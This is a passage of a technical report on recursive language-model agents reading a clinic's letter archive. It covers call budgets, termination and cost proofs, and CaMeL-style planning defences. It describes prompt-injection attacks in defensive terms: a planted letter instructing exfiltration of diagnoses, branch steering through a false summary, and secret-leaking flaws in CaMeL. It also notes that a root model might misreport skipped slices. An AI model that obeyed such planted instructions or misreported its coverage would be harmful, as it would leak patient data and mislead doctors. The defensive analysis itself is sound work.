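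Zhang and colleagues had found that results on that set, LongCoT-mini, depended heavily on the instructions. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems alone, 50.6% as an RLM at depth 1, and 65.6% when it also received detailed advice on dividing up the work. On the mathematics problems, using the RLM without this advice lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6%.

Avoiding sub-calls may be sensible for puzzles that Python can solve exactly. At the clinic, a root model that avoided them would be back to searching the letters for keywords. A maximum depth of 1 doesn't guarantee that any model reads the letters, so the clinic should check from outside the model that leaf calls covered every slice.

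### Training models to recurse

Training could reduce the coding mistakes and the bad decisions about when to stop. Zhang and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, on records of Qwen3-Coder working as an RLM. They reasoned that a leaf call is an ordinary request the model can already handle, so they trained only the root model's part. They started with 2,250 recorded runs and removed those that scored zero or ended after one round, which left 1,072.

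They also had to correct mistakes by the teacher, Qwen3-Coder, which had misused the command for giving a final answer in 16% of the rounds and the command for returning a variable in 13%. The resulting model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, beat the untrained model by a median of 28% across the four tasks and ran more than three times as fast, although the training texts came from unrelated tasks. Training took 48 hours of high-end graphics processor time. A clinic that can host only a small model may therefore gain more from this kind of training than from extra levels of calls.

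*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes training two models with 27 billion parameters to handle longer chains of calls. The models learn to solve one task in a series per call and hand the rest to a new call. The sub-calls in the training data are fake, and a program supplies their answers. Of the 2,479 training dialogues, 202 show a call that correctly stopped after failing twice, and the researchers left out calls that submitted the same answer both times. The examples of correct stopping address the repeated checking that Wang observed.

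In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns better when each call receives only its own sub-task. They trained small models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One version received the full record of the calculation so far, while the recursive version received only the current sub-problem and returned only the answer.

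Both versions were almost perfect on calculations up to the length they had trained on. On calculations 25% to 50% longer, the recursive version scored 99.3% and the version with the full record scored 24.5%. The researchers traced the difference to shortcuts that the full-record version had learned. In one test, a number elsewhere in the record always matched the correct answer during training. When the researchers broke that link, the full-record version still gave that number 92.7% of the time. The recursive version couldn't learn the shortcut because it never received the number.

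These were six-layer models doing exact arithmetic, with no REPL and no documents. The result is a reason to expect benefits from training on isolated sub-tasks, but it is not yet evidence about archives. It also depends on each sub-problem containing everything needed to solve it. That is guaranteed in arithmetic but not with the clinic's letters, because one patient's letters can end up in different slices.

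## Limits on the number, depth and cost of calls

Training may make a root model less wasteful, but it doesn't cap the cost of a question. A limit on recursion depth stops sub-calls from starting further sub-calls forever, but it bounds the number of calls only if there is also a limit on fan-out, the number of sub-calls that one call starts.

### How depth and fan-out multiply

If every call above the lowest level starts *b* sub-calls and the maximum depth is *D*, the run makes *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*D* sub-calls.

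| Depth | Sub-calls with a fan-out of 20 | Sub-calls with a fan-out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 420 | 4,002,000 |
| 3 | 8,420 | about 8 billion |

The last column uses the clinic's 2,000 slices. Without a limit on fan-out, even a depth of 1 allows unlimited spending, because the root model's code can repeat the same leaf call in a loop.

Making more calls doesn't always increase the number of tokens a run reads. Suppose each call divides its part of the archive among 20 sub-calls, down to depth 3. Only the 8,000 calls at the bottom read letters, and each reads five. The run makes about four times as many calls as the 2,000-slice version but still reads 60 million tokens of letters. That number rises sharply when sub-calls start again on the whole archive instead of dividing their own part of it.

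The root model's context window limits its number of rounds, but not the number of sub-calls in each round. At depth 2, every first-level sub-call also has its own rounds. If a window allows 136 rounds, the run can make 136 + 136² = 18,632 sub-calls even if each round starts only one. Zhang and colleagues point out that a program could remove the limit on rounds by moving the root model's history into a variable, although they would normally limit the rounds at every level anyway.

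### Seven limits and their gaps

| Limit | What it caps | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Levels of sub-calls | The number of calls on each level |
| Fan-out | Sub-calls started by one call | Growth from one level to the next |
| Root turns | Rounds of code from the root model | Sub-calls within a round |
| Total calls | Model requests in the whole run | The length of each request |
| Tokens | Text that the models read and write | Waiting time, and price differences between models |
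| Time | Hours from start to finish | Work done by calls running side by side |
| Money | The provider's charges | Work on the clinic's own server |

"Total calls" should mean requests to a model. A sub-call with its own REPL makes a new request in every round, so counting it as one call would leave most of its requests uncounted.

A token limit can't replace a time limit. In Wang's reproduction, the DeepSeek run that spent over twelve minutes checking its work used only 11,715 tokens, about 16 a second, so a token limit high enough for normal runs would not have stopped it.

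A money limit does not restrict leaf calls when a clinic runs its own model, because no provider charges for them. The recorded cost stays at zero even if the server is busy all night. With hosted models, money is a more informative measure than tokens, because a token from a strong root model may cost many times as much as one from a cheap leaf model.

The clinic therefore needs limits on total calls, tokens and time. Limits on depth and fan-out still help catch mistakes early. If the clinic expects only leaf calls, a sub-call that tries to start another is a sign that something has gone wrong, even when plenty of budget remains.

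### One counter for the whole run

DSPy's *RLM*, the manual page for an RLM module in a framework for building language-model programs, describes a shared counter. The module has three limits, with these defaults:

- 20 rounds of code from the root model
- 50 sub-calls in the whole run
- 10,000 characters of printed output returned to the root model per round

Code can start sub-calls one at a time or submit a list of prompts as a batch. Each prompt in a batch counts separately, so a batch of three uses three of the 50 calls. If the code exceeds the limit, the module raises an error and passes it to the root model, which can finish the work in ordinary Python.

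A shared counter limits the total number of calls in a run, however they are nested. If every call must first take one unit from a common supply of 50, the run can make at most 50 calls. With separate limits, each new call has its own allowance, so the total allowance grows with the number of calls.

The RLM software fast-rlm has both kinds of limit. By default, each subagent can make 20 model calls, and an example in the documentation sets the maximum depth to 5. If every call started another subagent, the formula would allow about 3.4 million sub-calls. The run would stop much sooner, though, because fast-rlm also adds up the tokens and money that all the subagents use. The example caps total spending at $3, and the default cap is $1.

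DSPy's counter covers only the module's two built-in functions for querying a model. If the clinic adds a tool that calls a model in some other way, those calls don't count, and if the tool starts another DSPy module, that module gets a new counter. The count also resets with every question, so a program that asks 100 questions can use the full call limit 100 times. The clinic could close these gaps by counting requests at the model server, which every call must go through, and by adding a daily limit. The module has no setting to limit time, tokens or money. DSPy marks it as experimental and lists call budgeting among the parts that may change.

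When sub-calls share a single budget, one that gets stuck can use up what the others need. Docker's *Budget*, part of the documentation for its agent software, describes a budget for the whole run, to which an operator can add named budgets for particular agents. The clinic might give the year 2019 its own budget within the total, so that if that year is badly scanned, the agent can still read the others. All of Docker's limits are optional, and a run has none by default.

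### Parallel calls and retries

Zhang and colleagues expect parallel calls to save time but complicate the system. One complication is enforcing a budget on the number of calls. DSPy runs up to eight calls from a batch at once. Suppose a program has one call left in its budget and eight threads check the counter at the same moment. If checking and updating the counter are separate steps, all eight threads can start a call. The program has to check and update the counter in a single step that only one thread can perform at a time.

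Tokens and money are harder to control because the exact amount used is available only when a reply arrives. In Docker's example of a stop message, $0.0312 has been spent against a limit of $0.0300. With eight of the clinic's leaf calls in progress, the overrun could reach about 250,000 tokens. To avoid this, the program can reserve the largest amount a call could use before starting it, then release whatever the call didn't use. It can calculate that maximum from the length of the prompt and a cap on the length of the reply.

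One counted call can become four requests, because DSPy's model client retries a failed request three times by default. With the default limits, a run can make 71 model calls: 20 by the root model, 50 sub-calls and one final call if the rounds run out. If each call needed all its retries, the provider would receive 284 requests.

Several layers of software may retry the same failure. If the client, the surrounding program and the model's own code each retry three times, one unreadable slice produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. The clinic should let only one layer retry and count every attempt.

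Lotus, a library for processing data with language models, can cache replies and reuse them when a program repeats a request. It has one limit for "physical" usage, which counts only the requests that reach the provider, and another for "virtual" usage, which also counts those answered from the cache. A loop that repeats a cached request costs nothing at the provider but may never end, so a limit on physical usage alone won't stop it.

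The clinic can estimate what the doctor's question needs. If each leaf call uses up to 32,000 tokens, including its instructions and reply, 2,000 calls use up to 64 million. Allowing for retries and the root model's own rounds, reasonable limits might be 2,200 requests, 75 million tokens and five hours. Those limits would be far too loose for a question that a keyword search and ten calls can answer. A small default budget is safer, and the root model should have to request a larger one from the doctor before it reads the whole archive.

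### When the budget runs out

DSPy allows 50 sub-calls by default, which would cover 50 of the clinic's slices, or 1,000 of its 40,000 letters. Even if each call took 500,000 characters, the approximate capacity DSPy gives for a call, the 50 calls would cover only about a tenth of the archive. The result the doctor receives when the calls run out matters as much as the limit itself.

Some software raises an error when a run exceeds a limit. fast-rlm does this for limits on tokens or money, and Google's Agent Development Kit does it for the number of model calls. Nobody can mistake an error for a complete answer. But if the run stops at slice 1,900 after three hours, the doctor loses the work done so far unless the program has saved it.

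DSPy tries to return an answer even when a run reaches a limit. If the root model uses all its rounds without submitting an answer, a separate call fills in the required fields from the run's history. The root model can also continue with what it has if the sub-calls run out first. In both cases, the answer doesn't have to state how much of the archive it leaves out, so the doctor could receive a list of patients that looks complete but is drawn from 2.5% of the letters.

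UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, a guide to the institute's testing software, explains that when a test case reaches a limit, it ends early and still receives a score, nearly always "incorrect". This simple rule is sensible for measuring a model, but incomplete results can be useful in practice. A clinic, for example, can use a list that covers 95% of its letters if the doctor knows which 5% to check by hand.

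The clinic's program should therefore attach a statement of coverage to every answer. The statement might list 1,900 slices for which leaf calls returned valid replies, 12 for which they failed and 88 for which they never started, with the letter numbers for the last two groups. The surrounding program must produce it from its own records, because a root model that skipped slices may also misreport them. Docker provides some of this information by naming the limit that stopped a run and recording a separate end reason, so that other software can distinguish a stopped run from a finished one.

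Failed calls need the same treatment even when the budget is sufficient. In a DSPy batch, a failed call returns text beginning with "[ERROR]" instead of an answer, and the other calls continue. If the root model's code discards replies it can't parse, 60 failed calls would silently remove 1,200 letters.

The order of reading also affects how useful a partial answer is. An agent that reads from oldest to newest will always miss the latest letters when it stops early, which could hide every reaction to a new drug. If it sorts letters by patient and reads the slices in random order, it can estimate the total from a partial count. For example, finding 210 patients in 70% of the slices suggests about 300 in all. The doctor still won't know who the other 90 are, so the program should save its completed slices and let the doctor pay to read the rest.

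Coverage shows only that a leaf call received the letters and replied. The call may still have overlooked a complaint.

### The bounded loop in λ_A

A counter stops an expensive run after it has started. In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) tries to calculate the maximum cost beforehand. λ_A adds features for agents to the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language for proving facts about programs. It treats each model or tool call as an "oracle", a function that returns an answer by unknown means.

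The agent's loop is a bounded fixpoint, written fix_*n* *e*, where *e* is the body of the loop and *n* is the number of steps left. Two rules define how it runs on a value *v*, such as the text of the conversation so far:

- fix_0 *e* *v* → *v*. With no steps left, the loop returns its current value.
- fix_*n* *e* *v* → *e* (fix_(*n*−1) *e*) *v*, for *n* above 0. The body runs on *v*. It also receives a self-reference, a function that continues the loop with one step fewer.

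Each use of the second rule is an unfolding. Liu's termination theorem states that the loop ends after at most *n* unfoldings if every oracle call ends. The cost theorem limits the total cost to *n* times the cost of the most expensive oracle call. With *n* = 20 and calls at $0.01 each, an agent could therefore spend at most $0.20.

Many real agents could benefit from such a guarantee. Liu analysed 835 agent configurations from public repositories and found 88 with no visible way to end their loop, and another 95 whose only stopping condition was a maximum number of steps. Liu checked only the configuration files, and an agent's other code sometimes contains a stopping condition that its file lacks. Liu puts the false-alarm rate for the 88 below 5%.

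### What happens with two self-references

The proof of termination in *n* unfoldings assumes that the body uses the self-reference at most once per step. This holds for a simple loop, which either continues or stops, but not for an agent that splits its work in two and continues on both halves.

If the body uses the self-reference *k* times, the number of unfoldings is *U*(*n*) = 1 + *k* · *U*(*n* − 1), with *U*(0) = 0. For *k* = 1 this gives *n*, as in Liu's theorem. When *k* is 2 or more, *n* still limits the depth but is no longer the maximum number of unfoldings. For *k* = 2 the formula gives 2^*n* − 1, so 20 steps allow 1,048,575 unfoldings. At one $0.01 call per unfolding, the maximum cost is about $10,486 instead of $0.20. With 20 uses and three steps, the formula gives 421, which is the root call plus the 420 sub-calls at depth 2 in the first table.

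λ_A's type system, which rejects certain programs before they run, does not enforce the assumption. It requires the body to have the type (τ → τ) → (τ → τ), meaning that the body takes a function from some kind of value to the same kind and returns another such function. For example, the body λ*s*. λ*x*. *s*(*s*(*m* *x*)) calls a model *m* on the text *x* and then uses the self-reference *s* twice. λ_A accepts this body because it has the required type. A linear type system, which tracks how often a program uses each value, could reject it.

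The promised number is wrong in this example, but the loop still ends because each use of the self-reference has fewer steps left. Liu verified the main proofs with Coq, a program that checks mathematical arguments. The list of verified results includes termination but omits the cost bound.

The cost theorem also assumes one oracle call per step, but Liu's standard agent makes two, one to the model and then one to a tool. Liu counts both in the tests and predicts up to 40 calls for a 20-step agent, which raises the maximum cost from $0.20 to $0.40. None of the five tested agents exceeded its prediction, and the 20-step research agent made only 15 calls. The tests don't include an agent whose cost doubles at each step, so they don't reveal the larger problem.

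The first rule also leaves the exhaustion problem unsolved. When the steps run out, the loop returns its current text, which has the same type as a finished answer, so the caller can't distinguish the two. Liu's overview instead describes a loop with zero steps as getting stuck, which would at least alert the caller.

λ_A's bound is still useful for an agent that runs one simple loop. For an RLM, the clinic would need to limit how often each step can branch or count the calls during the run. A shared counter set to 20 calls would restore the $0.20 maximum for any body, as long as no call costs more than $0.01.

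### Whether a depth limit makes the agent too weak

Tight limits could prevent an agent from solving hard problems. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* examines how much a model can compute when each call's context holds at most about *S* tokens. The text of paused calls doesn't count towards *S*, because the program can store it elsewhere.

| Sub-calls allowed | Problems the model can solve |
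|---|---|
| None | At most those that take a computer about *S*² steps |
| A fixed number of levels | Those that a computer can solve with about *S* units of memory |
| Unlimited levels | Those that take a number of steps exponential in *S* |

If *S* grows as a polynomial in the length of the input, the last two rows correspond to the complexity classes PSPACE and EXPTIME. Computer scientists widely believe that EXPTIME is larger, but nobody has proved it, so the claim that fixed depth is weaker rests on a well-supported conjecture.

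The paper's experiments suggest that deeper recursion can help in practice. The researchers trained equally small models to evaluate positions in Go on a 4×4 board, which requires first evaluating the position after each possible move. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model reproduced the full correct search 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a model that kept everything in one context and 5.6% for one that erased finished work.

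The theoretical advantage of unlimited depth also requires an unlimited number of tokens. The construction in the proof may need exponentially many levels, and the basic model may solve the same sub-problem repeatedly because it doesn't save answers. A calculation with 2^60 steps could take more than 10^18 tokens. A clinic with a budget of 75 million tokens couldn't finish it, even with no limit on depth. The researchers' experiments also had a finite budget.

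The theorems require a context as long as the input. Their upper bound on what a model can compute at a fixed depth also assumes that any tools it uses have limited memory. An RLM's REPL can hold variables much larger than the context window, so this bound doesn't apply to it.

The paper also notes that recursion doesn't remove the need to read a long input, and reading an archive needs very little depth. With a fan-out of 20, three levels reach 8,000 slices and four reach 160,000. If the clinic allows a fan-out of 2,000, one level covers all its letters. A budget too small for those leaf calls would harm the doctor's answer far more than a depth limit of 1.

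Some archive questions do resemble the Go searches. To put a patient's undated letters in order, the agent might have to guess the date of one, work out what that implies for the others, and go back if it finds a contradiction. The clinic could allow three or four levels for such a question while keeping the same limit on total calls.

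## Replacing general code with a small set of operations

A counter can stop a run that makes too many calls, but the root model still writes the code that determines what each call does, and nobody has checked that code. The clinic can limit what the calls do by restricting what the model may write, but it needs the sandbox with or without that restriction.

### From a form to general Python

| Interface | What the model writes | How the agent looks for side effects | What becomes impossible |
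|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions with parameters | The blanks in a form, such as a drug and two dates | It runs a search that a programmer wrote earlier | Any question that nobody prepared |
| Restricted query language | One query, such as a SELECT on a single view | It retrieves letters by date, drug or wording | Recognising a complaint by its meaning |
| Operator library | A choice or chain of ready-made operations | It splits the archive, runs a leaf call on every slice and merges the lists | Any step that has no operator |
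| Restricted interpreter | A program in a small part of Python | Its own loop starts the leaf calls | Using packages, or functions that the clinic hasn't supplied |
| General Python | Any program | Any method the model can think of | Predicting the run in advance |

A form can be the best choice for a question that doctors ask often. A programmer writes the search once, including its leaf calls, and tests it on letters for which the clinic already knows the answers. The model only fills in the drug and the dates. But the agent can't answer if a doctor asks whether the reaction was more common at the higher dose and the form has no field for doses.

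A query language can handle new combinations of dates and drugs, but it misses the same complaints a keyword search misses. It becomes much more useful once leaf calls have read the archive and stored every complaint in a table, because ordinary queries can then answer later questions about complaints.

With general Python, the clinic can't always know what a program will do before running it. No method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. The narrower interfaces can avoid this problem by leaving out unlimited loops.

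Small operations add almost no delay. According to *λ_A*, a branch takes about 5 microseconds and a five-step loop about 11, whereas a typical model call takes one to three seconds.

### The operators of λ-RLM

λ-RLM is an operator library for reading long texts. Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, kept the RLM's stored input and its sub-calls but removed the code that the root model writes. The library has seven ordinary operators and one that calls a model.

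| Operator | What it takes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | A text and a number *k* | *k* consecutive pieces |
| PEEK | A text and two positions | The text between them |
| MAP | A function and a list | The function's result for every item |
| FILTER | A test and a list | The items that pass |
| REDUCE | A rule for combining two items, and a list | A single value |
| CONCAT | A list of texts | One text |
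| CROSS | Two lists | Every pair with one item from each |
| *M* | A text that fits in the context window | The model's reply |

Each operator has a type. MAP, for example, has the type (α → β) × [α] → [β], so it takes a function from α to β and a list of α values, and returns a list of β values. A program can therefore check that the operators in a plan fit together before running them.

A run has five steps:

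1. The program stores the archive in a REPL and loads the operators.
2. The model receives the archive's length and first 500 characters. It picks one of six task types from a menu: search, classify, aggregate, pairwise, summarise or multi-hop.
3. If the text fits in the context window, the program makes one ordinary model call and stops.
4. Otherwise a planner, which is ordinary code, looks up the chain of operators for that task type. It also sets the number of pieces *k* and the maximum leaf size *t*.
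5. The program runs the chain once.

The recursion follows a fixed rule. If a text *P* has at most *t* tokens, the result is *M*(*P*). If it is longer, the program splits it into *k* pieces, applies the same rule to each piece, and combines the results with REDUCE. For most task types, the model therefore only reads the leaves after the menu choice. The summarise and multi-hop plans also use the model to combine results.

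For the doctor's question, the "classify" plan would split the archive, run a leaf call on every slice and join the lists. The "search" plan would be dangerous because it examines the opening of each piece and drops pieces that seem irrelevant. The detailed algorithm does this at every level of the recursion. With *k* = 2, the first split produces two halves of 30 million tokens, and the filter would judge each half by its first 3,000 tokens, or two letters. The clinic should choose the task type itself instead of leaving it to a model that has received only 500 characters.

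The "pairwise" plan could find the patient whose drug change and later rash are in different slices. Leaf calls would list every drug change and every complaint, with the patient and date. Ordinary code would then pair the two lists and keep the pairs in which the patient matches and the complaint came later. If the leaf calls found 6,000 changes and 9,000 complaints, the code would compare 54 million pairs without another model call. The plan would still miss a patient whose name is spelled differently in the two letters, unless the records include a patient number.

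### Why λ-RLM always ends

λ_A's loop ends because a counter runs down. λ-RLM has no counter, and its recursion ends because the text keeps shrinking. Roy and colleagues give each text a rank, which is the number of splits it still needs: ⌈log_*k*(*n*/*t*)⌉, where *n* is its length and the brackets mean rounding up. A text of rank 0 goes straight to the model. Any longer text splits into pieces of about *n*/*k* tokens, and because *k* is at least 2, each piece has a lower rank. The rank is a whole number, so it reaches 0 after finitely many splits.

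The rank of the whole archive is the recursion depth, *d* = ⌈log_*k*(*n*/*t*)⌉. The clinic's 60 million tokens and leaf size of 30,000 give *n*/*t* = 2,000. With *k* = 2, the depth is 11, because 2,000 lies between 2^10 = 1,024 and 2^11 = 2,048. The run therefore makes at most 2,048 leaf calls, plus one for the menu, regardless of any instructions in the letters.

The proof assumes that every model call ends, so the clinic still needs a time limit on each call. The count also assumes that ordinary code merges the results. If a model merges them, as in the "summarise" plan, every split needs one more call, which adds 2,047 calls when *k* = 2.

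The cost of a run follows a recurrence:

*T*(*n*) = *k* · *T*(*n*/*k*) + *C*_merge(*k*), with *T*(*t*) = *C*(*t*)

Here *T* is the total cost, *C*(*t*) is the cost of one leaf call and *C*_merge(*k*) is the cost of combining *k* results. The clinic knows the prices and the size of the archive, so it can calculate the cost and show it to the doctor before the run starts. In Roy and colleagues' worked example, which counts categories in a text of 131,000 tokens, the planner chose five slices and estimated that the run would take six calls and cost $0.17.

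Roy and colleagues also claim to prove that *k* = 2 always minimises cost, but their proof minimises only an upper limit on it. The claim fails for the clinic. With *k* = 2,000, the recurrence gives 2,000 leaf calls and one merge of 2,000 lists. With *k* = 2, it gives 2,048 leaf calls and 2,047 merges of two lists each, which is about twice as much merging. The paper is also inconsistent about *k*. Its worked example uses *k* = 5, its detailed algorithm uses a square-root formula, and its discussion of the tests describes *k* = 2 as too few chunks.

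### How little the accuracy guarantee promises

A run that is guaranteed to finish can still return a wrong answer. λ-RLM's accuracy theorem covers the worst case, in which one wrong leaf call makes the whole result wrong. If each leaf call is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that 2,000 leaf calls are all right is 0.99^2,000, or about 2 in a billion. The theorem gives a minimum, so the real accuracy may be higher, but this minimum is too low to be useful to the clinic.

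The theorem's guaranteed minimum accuracy falls exponentially with the text's length, because the theorem raises leaf accuracy to the number of leaves, which grows in proportion to the text. Roy and colleagues instead conclude from the theorem that accuracy declines only as a power of the length, much more slowly than when a model reads everything in one call. That would follow only if the exponent were the depth.

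The same mistake affects the planner, which estimates a plan's accuracy by raising leaf accuracy to the power of the depth. For the clinic, that gives 0.99^11, or about 90%, even with perfect merging. This is above the 80% target used in the tests, so the planner would accept the plan, although the chance that all 2,048 leaves are right is about one in a billion.

A more useful part of the theorem covers answers in which each item depends on one leaf and the merging is exact. Each item is then as accurate as its leaf call, however large the archive is. The doctor's list is mostly of this kind. At 99% accuracy, about 20 of the 2,048 leaf calls would contain an error. The clinic has to measure the accuracy of the leaf calls itself, by checking a sample of slices by hand.

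### λ-RLM against the ordinary RLM

Roy and colleagues compared λ-RLM with the ordinary RLM on four tasks, using nine open-weight models with 7 to 405 billion parameters. Each model served as both root and leaf. λ-RLM scored higher in 29 of the 36 comparisons. Its largest average gain across the four tasks was 21.9 points, for Qwen3-8B, and it was up to 4.1 times faster.

| Task | Ordinary RLM, average | λ-RLM, average | Models that did better with the ordinary RLM |
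|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval | 26.6% | 36.8% | 1 of 9 |
| OOLONG | 40.0% | 54.4% | 2 of 9 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 18.7% | 45.7% | 0 of 9 |
| CodeQA | 37.0% | 42.6% | 4 of 9 |

These averages come from the scores the paper lists for each model. Its summary reports larger gains, such as 10.8 points on CodeQA, where the listed scores give 5.6.

λ-RLM gained most on OOLONG-Pairs, where ordinary code builds the pairs after leaf calls have labelled the items. Four of the seven losses were on CodeQA, and six involved models that Roy and colleagues class as strong. They attribute these losses to methods that the fixed operators can't express. On CodeQA, strong models moved freely between files, cut programs at the boundaries of functions and went back to reread earlier parts. On the other tasks, they wrote clever text searches or adjusted the size of their batches. The losses were between 2 and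 7 points, and with only 23 CodeQA questions, one question is worth more than 4 points.

Small models benefited most, which matters to a clinic that can't host a large one. With λ-RLM, Qwen3-8B averaged 35.7%, about the same as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model running as an ordinary RLM (36.1%), and took a third of the time. In a separate test on OOLONG, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 48.3% to 24.1% when it was allowed to write free-form code. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from weak models not having to write code.

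According to the published algorithm, λ-RLM sends any text that fits in the context window to the model in one call. Five of the nine models have windows of 128,000 tokens, and most of the test texts were no longer than that, so λ-RLM should have scored about the same as those models did alone. It scored far better, presumably because the tests set a limit below the window size, as the worked example does with 32,000 tokens. The tests are also weak evidence of how λ-RLM would perform on an archive of 60 million tokens, where the number of leaves is several hundred times higher.

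### How CaMeL plans before it reads

λ-RLM restricts how the agent reads, but it has no rules about where the results may go. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds such rules. It lets the model write a program, though only in a restricted part of Python and only before it has received any untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. At the clinic, a run would go like this:

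1. A planning model receives the doctor's question and a description of the available functions. It writes the whole plan as a program.
2. An interpreter runs the plan. When a step requires reading, the interpreter passes the letters to a separate model that has no tools and can only return a value, such as a list of patients.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. When the plan combines values, the interpreter keeps track of where the result came from.
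4. Before every tool call, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, and either allows the call or blocks it. Each policy is a short Python function.

Suppose the planted letter contains an instruction to send the diagnoses to an outside address. The reading model might follow it and repeat the request in its reply, but the interpreter treats that reply as data, and the plan has no step for sending mail. If the doctor had asked the agent to email the list to a colleague, the plan would include a step for sending mail, and the letter might supply a false address. The label would show that the address came from a letter, and a policy could block the message.

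The labels for who may read each piece of data would be useful even without an attacker. If the agent can read every letter but each doctor may see only their own patients, a policy can use the labels to keep other doctors' patients out of the answer. A sandbox can't do this because it doesn't track which letter each line of the answer came from.

Another drawback of planning before reading is that the model can't print three letters to see their layout, as the root model of an RLM does. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a description of every tool's output format, because the planning model writes code to process that output before any of it exists.

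Some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points to work in which the untrusted data determine the next steps. For example, a letter might read "see the enclosed protocol and follow it". The paper also describes branch steering, an attack that manipulates a choice within the plan without changing the plan itself. If the clinic's plan uses an annual summary whenever one exists and reads the letters otherwise, an attacker can plant a false summary.

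### CaMeL's results and its successors

The main test for CaMeL is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, and 35 goals that an attacker tries to achieve through planted text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that, in the 2025 results, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and kept comparable task performance. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called it the first real exception to two and a half years of very little progress.

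Later tests found a higher cost. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with CaMeL's policies on and off. They compared it with Randori, an agent they built in their own new language. The last column combines both models' results and includes only runs that finished.

| System | Tasks done with GPT-5.2 | Tasks done with MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks |
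|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 864 |

Even with its policies off, CaMeL stopped more than 99% of these attacks. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the plan for the user's task would never call. Turning the policies on stopped the remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half, because many legitimate tasks use untrusted data in a sensitive step, such as paying a bill described in a file. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks.

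The clinic's agent has few sensitive steps. It reads letters and shows a list to a doctor, so most of its protection would come from the fixed plan, and the policies would probably block less legitimate work than they do in banking.

Garby and colleagues also found two leaks in CaMeL. The first is in its interpreter. When a plan assigns a value under a condition that depends on a secret, the interpreter marks the variable as secret. But if the secret causes the plan to skip the assignment, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value now reveals the secret. The second leak is in the loop that retries failed plans, which runs outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so a program that keeps retrying can extract the secret one bit at a time.

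Their own language has a machine-checked proof that secret inputs don't influence public outputs. The proof doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. Randori also has a practice phase, in which the model tests and repairs its plan on an artificial world before the program gives it access to the real one. A clinic could do the same with a few dozen invented letters in the same layout as the real ones.

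A Randori plan can declare in advance that a sensitive step may use a particular piece of untrusted data. Without this option, Randori completed 26 tasks with MiMo-v2.5, down from 31. Both successful attacks relied on this option. The user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file requested, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No system of labels can detect a false bill if the user has told the agent to trust it.

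CaMeLoT adds a check before the plan starts. It converts the plan into a diagram of its possible states. A model checker, a program that examines every path through the diagram, then tests the plan against rules about the order of steps. The clinic could require that, once the agent has read letters, a person approves any message before it goes out. If a path breaks the rule, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the plan before any tool or leaf calls. The checker assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

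CaMeL's use of Python is another weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that even a restricted version of Python keeps features that make programs hard to analyse, such as variables that can change type and errors that change which code runs next. The paper proposes a small language built for security, with bounded loops and simple conditions.

Stronger models seem to lose less performance under these restrictions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In their version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, while 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1. They warn that this result may reflect the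 particular attacks in the benchmark.

### The case for general code

A doctor who receives 300 names may next ask whether the reaction depends on the dose, after allowing for age. A model with Python can run that analysis in a few lines, but λ-RLM has no operator for it. Nobody can foresee every such question, so the doctor must wait for a programmer to add each missing operator. Models also know Python well, while Garby and colleagues list their language's unfamiliarity as one of Randori's disadvantages.

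General code can also greatly reduce the amount of text a model has to process. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that copies a meeting transcript from a document store into a sales database. If the model calls each tool directly, the transcript passes through its context twice, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. If the model writes code instead, the transcript goes from one tool to the other without entering the context, and the model loads only the tool descriptions it needs. Anthropic says this reduces the total from 150,000 tokens to 2,000.

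An outside test, *Code execution with MCP* by the industry research firm AIMultiple, found a smaller but still large saving of 77% of tokens overall. The model wrote 2.2 times as much because it had to produce the code, and providers usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads.

Keeping data out of the context also helps privacy. In Anthropic's example, the surrounding program replaces names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the model receives them, and restores the real values when the code passes the placeholders to another tool. A clinic with a hosted root model could use this to keep patients' names on its own computers.

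The boldest argument for general code is that a good sandbox makes restriction unnecessary. If the code runs in a virtual machine with no network, a read-only copy of the letters and a fixed number of sub-calls, even a malicious program can't upload the letters, delete them or exceed the sub-call limit. A restricted language would then guard against harms that the sandbox already prevents. It would also add a home-made interpreter, which can have its own flaws, as CaMeL's did.

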